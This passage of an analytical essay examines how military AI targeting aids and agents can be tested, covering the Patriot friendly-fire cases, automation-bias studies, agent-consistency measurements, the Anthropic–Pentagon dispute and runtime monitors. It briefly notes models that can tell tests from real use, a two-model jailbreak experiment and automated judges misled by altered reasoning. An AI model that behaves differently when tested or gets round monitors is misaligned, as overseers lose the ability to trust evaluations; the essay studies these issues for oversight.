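Rare mistakes make the shortage worse. Twenty operators who each judge 50 images make 1,000 decisions, but if the recogniser is wrong on one image in 100, only about ten of those decisions are evidence about c. Testers can plant extra mistakes, but operators who see one every few minutes may stay more alert than they would in the field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A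 catch rate measured with many planted mistakes is therefore probably higher than operators would achieve with a machine that is seldom wrong.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it classified targets using rules that programmers had written, not machine learning. But its crews already supervised software that classified targets for them, as many military operators of AI do now.

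On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and that the Tornado's flight path happened to fit them.

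The battery crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

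The inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts it at less than ten seconds. If the crew did have a minute, waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

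On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the main fighting, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. These shootings look very rare relative to the number of friendly flights. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If each sortie counts as one trial, the rate was about one shooting per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a test with 3,000 friendly flights would have had only a 14% chance of producing at least one shooting.

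Even so, the Army had warning of the problem. Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests, and IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley writes that the Army assumed operators would make up for the classification errors, an assumption "never verified empirically during testing". Testers treated the soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators new to a system may not know what they are missing.

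Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. Patriot had become more automatic over 25 years, and the crews' job had changed from operating it to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills.

When the Army tested new Patriot software in about 2006, friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent. The crews had too little training for the test, so testers could not tell from the results which problems came from the software and which from inexperience. Testers rewrote parts of the script to work around the crews' difficulties, which made the test easier to complete but less informative. Afterwards, the Army's evaluator could require a plan to fix the equipment but had no authority to demand better training.

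The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That is reasonable advice for a war in which friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but more control can also make things worse. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification.

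### Time and independent information

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One reviewer checking that many in 24 hours, without a break, would have 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers splitting the same work over the same hours would have more than 14 minutes for each target, so a high daily total does not prove that the checks were superficial.

The information reviewers have matters as much as the time they have. A reviewer who spent an hour checking the Minab school against the main military database would still have found it listed as a military site.

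Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. A reviewer with independent sources, such as recent reports from people on the ground, catches 80 of them and passes 20. Another reviewer, who relies on the imagery that the machine used, catches 40 and passes 60, because the same things can mislead both the machine and the person. If a net makes a lorry look like a launcher to the software, the lorry may well look like one to an analyst too.

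The catch rate alone can mislead. In the table, both of these reviewers also reject 5% of the 900 correct nominations, and a third reviewer decides by tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Has independent sources | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Uses the same imagery | 60 | 45 | 6.6% |
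| Tosses a coin | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The coin-tosser catches more wrong targets than the reviewer with the same imagery, but only by rejecting half of all nominations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests should measure both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

### Experiments on trust in a machine's advice

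Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) tested how military personnel respond to a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in its two experiments showed strong aversion to the algorithm instead of automation bias. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when the information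 was more detailed.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But as the coin-tosser example shows, someone can be reluctant to approve recommendations without being good at finding errors. Greater acceptance is not always an improvement either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept both its correct and its incorrect recommendations.

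Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In easy trials where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, as estimated with a statistical model. The estimate was 18.2% for a comparison group of 702 young civilians with some university education.

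The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of the easy AI trials, but this is weak evidence of distrust because the study counts everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. The figure is based on 516 trials, which is close to the expected total of easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). These trials must therefore include many in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

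Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when its testing and training were described as still under way. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it means that a good test result can change how operators behave. If a machine was tested in clear weather but not in snow, its good score may still lead operators to trust it more in snow.

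People with no way to check the advice can do much worse. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. They had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

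| Experiment | Participants | Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | Accuracy before its advice | Accuracy after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 135 | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online | 423 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but these participants had to rely on memory, which may explain much of the difference.

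However, operators who are able to check an AI's advice may still miss its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people without AI made mistakes 4% of the time, and people with it made mistakes 32% to 35% of the time.

Expertise reduces automation bias, though not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other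 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

These results vary too much for an army to assume that its own operators would catch the machine's errors at any of the reported rates. The rate depends on the people, the task, what they can check and how often the machine has been right before.

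### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

People also choose wrong targets when they work without AI, so the fair comparison is with the staff who would otherwise do the work. The US Air Force made this comparison in its 2025 DASH experiments, in which software and human staffs drew up battle plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, human staffs took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

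That comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance, and the organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software in the second experiment was only about as accurate as people. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, so a person checking one supplier's output would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each solution to keep up. Even so, the results seriously challenge the assumption that human planning is safer.

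AI advice can also be worth having even if it sometimes misleads people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects were the same at every error rate, the advice would improve accuracy overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. The threshold would be about 42% for students, whom wrong feedback harmed more. But people may trust a more accurate machine more, and each wrong answer would then do more damage.

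Suppose a staff working alone would choose 120 wrong targets out of 1,000, and a machine chooses 50. A reviewer catches 40% of the machine's 50 mistakes but also rejects 2% of its 950 correct choices. That leaves 30 wrong targets approved and 19 correct ones rejected, or 49 mistakes in all, compared with 50 without the review. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the machine accounts for almost all of the improvement. But the reviewer has prevented 20 wrong attacks while blocking 19 correct ones, which is a good result for an army that puts avoiding wrong attacks first.

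A lower error rate can still lead to more wrong attacks if the number of targets grows. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. With the error rates above, the human-led process would produce 12 wrong targets a year and the AI system more than 900.

### What a trial has to measure

To find out whether an operator is an effective safeguard for a given task, testers need to compare people alone, the machine alone and the two together on cases where the correct answer is known. They should count attacks on wrong targets separately from rejections of correct ones. They also need to include objects that the machine failed to flag, because operators may stop looking for these. Kahn and colleagues could not measure that kind of error, since their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

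The operators should be ordinary crews with the training, workload, information and time they would have in the field. Planted mistakes should resemble the machine's real ones, such as misidentifying a lorry under a net, because random errors may be much easier to spot. Some sessions should contain long runs of correct output before the first mistake, as in the mammogram experiment. Testers should record what each operator looked at, to learn whether a correct rejection was based on independent information or general caution.

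A trial like this can be fairly small if the claim is modest. Suppose 20 crews each face ten planted mistakes. If the correlation between one crew's decisions is 0.1, those 200 decisions are equivalent to about 105 independent trials, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. Testers could then easily distinguish the reviewer who passes 20 wrong targets from the one who passes 60. But to show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 99% of mistakes, they would need the equivalent of 299 independent catches without a miss. With the same correlation and ten mistakes per crew, that would take 57 crews, or 114 people at two per crew.

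## Do language models and agents undermine testing in a new way?

An operator checking a recogniser's output judges one object at a time, but one working with an AI agent sees only the result of many steps. The agent may already have searched several databases, run other software, drawn on notes from earlier sessions and handed parts of the job to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

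*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent can pass every required test and still give evaluators little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The argument from test results to field behaviour is weak because established test methods rely on assumptions that are doubtful for agents.

### Judging a whole course of action

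An agent that takes ten steps towards a plan, with three options at each step, can follow 3^10, or 59,049, different paths. Two paths may end in the same plan even though the agent checked recent reports in one and relied on an old database entry in the other. A tester who scores only the plan gives both runs the same mark, but an agent that relies on old entries will eventually plan an attack on something that is no longer there. Testers therefore have to judge the whole path, which researchers call a trajectory.

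*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the usual definition of reliability hard to apply. Engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face, and under which conditions the reliability figure holds. But an agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, users can ask it for almost anything, and its tools and data keep changing.

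### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues collected 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 test practices, counting a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then worked out which assumptions about the system under test each method relies on, and found eight in total.

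| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent invents courses of action as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small differences early in a run affect every later step |
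| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send one another free text that no specification covers |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Agents work quickly, change over time and delegate to one another |

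In one of the paper's command scenarios, an agent tracks military units and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal is to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another is to move the unit protecting the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A test designer who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. The agent also chooses which logistics and reporting systems to query, so testers cannot know in advance what information it will have. When new units come under the commander, the agent starts tracking them too, so the system covers more than it did when the testers approved it.

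In a second scenario, an agent drafts plans for a campaign. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents and combines their answers. Two staffs that enter identical information may receive different plans even if neither staff makes a mistake. The agent retains information from earlier planning sessions, so it may plan differently in June than it did in a March test, even if nobody has updated it. It may also shift its priorities, and testers have to work out whether it responded to new intelligence or misinterpreted what the commander wanted.

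The three subordinate agents may also return answers that are each sound but assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The fault then appears only when the planning agent combines the answers. Human staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

### How much of this is new?

Several of the eight assumptions were already doubtful before language models. Video frames of one lorry are not independent trials, updates to a system make earlier test results less relevant, and the Patriot crews of 2003 could not reliably correct their system's mistakes. Testers of dogfighting software also have to judge a series of choices.

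An assurance case for a recogniser can use version records to show that a squadron has the same model the testers had. Memory creates a newer difficulty, because an agent can pass that check and still behave differently if its memory has changed. Letting an agent choose its own inputs also creates a new problem. If testers jam a radar to see how well the agent copes, and it consults other sources, both the conditions and its information have changed. The testers then can't easily tell which change affected the plan.

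The free text that agents exchange can also make a group less safe than its members. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two language models. Each complied less than 3% of the time on its own, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them. They also cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than ordinary variation between runs. A test of the whole group may therefore miss a real difference unless testers first measure that variation.

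An army could avoid many of these problems by giving an agent a fixed list of tools and sources and wiping its memory after each session. The agent would then be closer to conventional software, but a planning agent would have to start from scratch each session. Buyers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a system they can test.

Richard and colleagues argue mostly from the properties of agents and the published descriptions of test methods. They ran no trials, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Their review is good evidence that the public record lacks a convincing argument that test results will hold in the field, but it does not show that any particular system is unsafe.

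### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think the record cannot support a broad claim such as "this planning system is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of conditions | A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road |
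| Testers can recognise an unsafe course behind an acceptable answer | Step-by-step review | Labelling each step is slow and costly |
| Software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | Rules that a separate program enforces | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule a program can check |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point | A steady average can hide unstable cases |
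| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and deliberate changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tests of deletion and rollback | Agents may act on old copies first |
| Testers can measure how the whole differs from its parts | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
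| Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents | Deliberately altered messages | Standard formats for such messages are still new |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spreads | Planted faults | Checks on messages miss a well-formed message that is wrong |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitoring of the whole group | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

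The claim about rules is one of the more promising to test. Suppose a separate program blocks every order from the planning agent until a named officer approves it. If the agent has no other way to send orders, testers can check that the rule holds by testing that program, without understanding how the language model reasons. This would not show whether the plans are good.

Judging the plans is harder. A second language model could grade the record of each run much faster than a human reviewer. But in the first test of such automated judges against expert grades, none did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, researchers changed only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that such judges are better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certification.

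An army could check how memory has changed an agent by keeping a frozen copy of the version it approved, giving that copy a sample of the working agent's requests, and comparing the answers. A growing difference would be a reason to test again. Richard and colleagues argue that approval should therefore be a continuing decision, with stated conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty.

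None of the ten claims covers human supervision. The paper lists it as one of the eight assumptions but does not assess how to support it, because that would require experiments with operators and a stable measure of the agent's normal behavior. In the unit-tracking scenario, an officer might approve nearly every proposal either because the proposals are good or because approval has become a habit. The paper recommends recording which proposals officers reject and why. It warns that without better evidence, the promise of human oversight rests only on an operator being present.

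### How consistent are agents?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the variation between runs. They tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web research and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

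If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of all runs. The consistent agent always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, so it scores 0.36. On a randomly chosen task, the chance of five successes in a row is 80% for the consistent agent and 33% for the erratic one. Staff could also learn which tasks the consistent agent fails at and avoid assigning them to it.

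With five runs per task, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the full results, the least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability.

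The scores below come from Princeton's *Provider*, which covers Google's Gemini models, and Princeton's *Agent*, which covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Here "consistency" also reflects whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The "reliability index" averages consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

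| Model | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
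| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by almost 24 percentage points, but consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. That conclusion depends on their measures of reliability, which they designed to be independent of accuracy. Engineers ordinarily define reliability as the probability that a system does its job. By that definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more reliable on GAIA than 2.5 Pro, because it failed half as often.

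GPT-5.5 was the least consistent of the four models on GAIA and the most consistent on τ-bench, so a commander can't assume that an agent that is consistent on one kind of work will be consistent on another. When the researchers rephrased GAIA's instructions without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%.

Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but this does not always help users find the failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is right on average, but its confidence does not show which tasks it failed. The researchers therefore paired successes with failures and measured how often the agent had reported more confidence in the success. Guessing would score 0.5. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 0.57. A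 reviewer who checked only the newer agent's least confident answers would be little better at finding failures than one who picked answers at random.

These tests involved web searches and airline bookings, and more capable models have come out since. Each test also used only one software set-up, and another might have given different scores. The figures are good evidence that we can learn little about an agent from a single run, but they are not estimates of how often an agent would fail in a headquarters.

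A model that can tell a test from real use weakens the evidence further, because it may behave differently in the field. In 2026 the Princeton researchers found and fixed two problems in their GAIA set-up: file names had revealed the test's name to agents, and agents had often gone straight to websites that held the answers.

Five runs can expose large variation but not rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent produces an unacceptable plan in fewer than one run in 100, testers need 299 runs of a scenario, all acceptable and all from the same starting memory. Fifty scenarios would require 14,950 plans. A computer could generate them quickly, but an officer who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 2,500 hours to assess them. Testers also cannot save time by extrapolating from short tasks to long ones, because the rate at which agents fail changes over the course of a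 task.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the reliability of language models became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not agree to their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human.

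In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that because these weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, they would need oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. He did not reject such weapons for good, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

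According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to drop its limits. He called the last two threats contradictory because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to worry about its supplier's restrictions.

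That worry was the Pentagon's main stated reason. According to Eastman (2026), *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, an article on a conservative legal blog, the central point made by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This argument is about who decides how Claude is used, and it would hold even if Amodei were right about reliability. The Pentagon could insist on the right to every lawful use and still conclude from its own tests that Claude was unfit for a weapon. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but not that Anthropic must supply a product for uses it considers unsafe, so the two sides could still disagree about the contract even if they agreed on every test result.

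The Pentagon went ahead with the label, and the courts have since disagreed about it. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the label "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, but her order bars it from telling military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

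Anthropic had brought a separate, narrower case in Washington, which was still pending when Fortune's *Judge* (2026) covered the California ruling. In September the Washington appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was weighing its options. Both cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier, so the rulings cannot settle whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

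### What test could settle the reliability claim?

Amodei's statement included no failure rate or reliability threshold. The claim carries some weight because suppliers seldom call their own product unfit for a use that a customer wants, but outsiders cannot check it without numbers. The Princeton results are consistent with the claim but do not establish it. An agent that books flights erratically might do better in a weapon that allows it only a few actions, or much worse against an enemy who tries to deceive it.

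To make the claim testable, the two sides would have to agree on a weapon, its task, the conditions and an acceptable rate of harm. Amodei's wording covers every fully autonomous weapon, so a single weapon in which a frontier model stayed within the agreed rate would refute the claim. A failure in one weapon would support the claim only for that weapon.

Suppose both sides chose a drone that picks out vehicles in a town, and agreed that it may attack no more than one in 1,000 of the civilian or friendly vehicles it encounters. Testers would hold the model, its tools and its starting memory constant, disarm the drone, and let a red team disguise vehicles and interfere with its sensors. People with no stake in the outcome would score every encounter. By the zero-failure formula, 2,995 independent encounters with civilian or friendly vehicles, none leading to an attack, would support the claim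 that the drone meets the limit at 95% confidence, for those conditions and that red team.

Evidence against the drone could come much sooner. In a trial planned for 300 encounters, two wrong attacks would be enough to reject the one-in-1,000 claim at 95% confidence. A drone that attacked one wrong vehicle in 100 would make two or more wrong attacks in about 80% of these trials. So if frontier models fall as far short as Amodei suggests, a fairly small trial could show it. Showing that a model is good enough would take about ten times as many encounters.

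Testers should also give trained crews the same encounters, because a government might accept a drone that makes fewer wrong attacks than people do. The test could measure both error rates, but governments would still have to decide which rate is acceptable. The result would apply only to the model tested, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for deploying new models, testers would have little time to repeat the test for the next one.

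## Which narrower claims can be certified?

"This drone identifies enemy vehicles reliably" is the kind of claim a manufacturer makes and an army would like to certify. No trial can confirm it, because the sentence doesn't tell testers where to fly, what to look for or how many mistakes to accept. They could test this version:

> The drone with camera C and software version 4.2 finds at least 90% of the uncovered vehicles of each of six listed types when it flies at 100 to 300 metres over the farmland of one named district, by day and without fog or smoke, from 1 May to 30 September. Under the same conditions, it marks as a target no more than one in 100 of the other vehicles it sees. Both figures hold at 95% confidence. The claim expires on 30 September, or earlier if the software, the camera or the enemy's methods change.

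The place, dates, weather, height and equipment make up the drone's operating envelope, the stated conditions under which the army approves its use. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Place | Footage from across the district, including sites the developers never saw |
| Season and light | Footage from the same months and hours, because crops and shadows change |
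| Sensor and software | Trials with production cameras, and records of the version each drone carries |
| Target list | Real vehicles of all six types, identified by some means other than the footage |
| Error rates and confidence | Enough independent vehicles, scored by people outside the company |
| Expiry date | An argument about how soon the landscape or the enemy will change |

The number of trials depends heavily on how many vehicle types are on the target list. The zero-failure formula requires 29 vehicles of each type without a miss, or 174 for all six types. But a drone that misses only 3% of vehicles would pass that test for all six types about once in 200 attempts. If testers use 200 vehicles of each type and allow up to 12 misses per type, the same drone passes for all six about 95% of the time. Testers then need 1,200 vehicles, plus at least 299 others to check for false alarms.

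The narrower claim covers only the type of vehicle, not whether it belongs to the enemy. Ukraine and Russia both use T-72 tanks, so a drone that recognises a T-72 perfectly still can't tell from its shape which side it belongs to. Someone else has to establish that, for example by confirming that no friendly tanks are in the district.

### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers can build some limits into the drone, so that it stays within them even if its AI makes a mistake. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system in use and stops or overrides it when it is about to leave set limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general design. For a drone that has to stay inside a zone, it works like this:

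1. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command such as "accelerate north".
2. A simple checker calculates where the command would take the drone, and whether a fallback manoeuvre could still keep it inside the zone from there.
3. If the fallback would still work, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If it would not, the switch sends the fallback's command instead, such as full braking.
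5. The checker repeats this many times a second, and the controller gets the drone back once a stated release condition holds.

The second step is the important one, because a drone can be inside the zone and already certain to leave it. If it flies at speed v towards the edge and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 20 metres a second, with braking of 5 metres a second squared, that is 40 metres. At 25 metres a second it is 62.5 metres, so a drone 50 metres from the edge at that speed can no longer stop in time. A winged aircraft can't stop in the air at all, so its fallback might be to turn and fly in a circle.

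The checker doesn't depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so developers can replace the neural network without verifying the checker again. This is very useful when software changes every few weeks. The idea predates the current interest in AI. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits the older design could handle.

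Engineers usually verify the fallback controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace that step. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s flown by neural networks avoided colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### A monitor with a record

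In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

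Auto GCAS is a runtime monitor, and the untrusted controller it monitors is the pilot. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* credits it with saving three F-22s as well.

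These are good results for a single manoeuvre, but they do not give a failure rate, because a tally of rescues leaves out the emergencies in which the system did not help and the times it pulled up needlessly. Popular Science also reported two rescues that were partly the pilot's work, because the pilot woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but the 12 rescues are too few to confirm that figure.

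The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single needless pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their timing, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it is too late to avoid a crash.

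"Do no harm" also means that Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. If its estimate of which way is up is wrong, it might roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. AFRL says the system relies on GPS and the terrain database, so a navigation fault can leave the aircraft without this protection.

Such a fault can occur on the same flight as an emergency. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot in Michigan lost GPS tracking, became disoriented in cloud at night and flew into a forest. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) lists disorientation as the cause and degraded GPS as a contributing factor. The crash suggests that engineers can't treat a navigation fault and an emergency as independent events when they estimate how much protection a monitor adds. It is not evidence that Auto GCAS failed.

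### What formal verification proves

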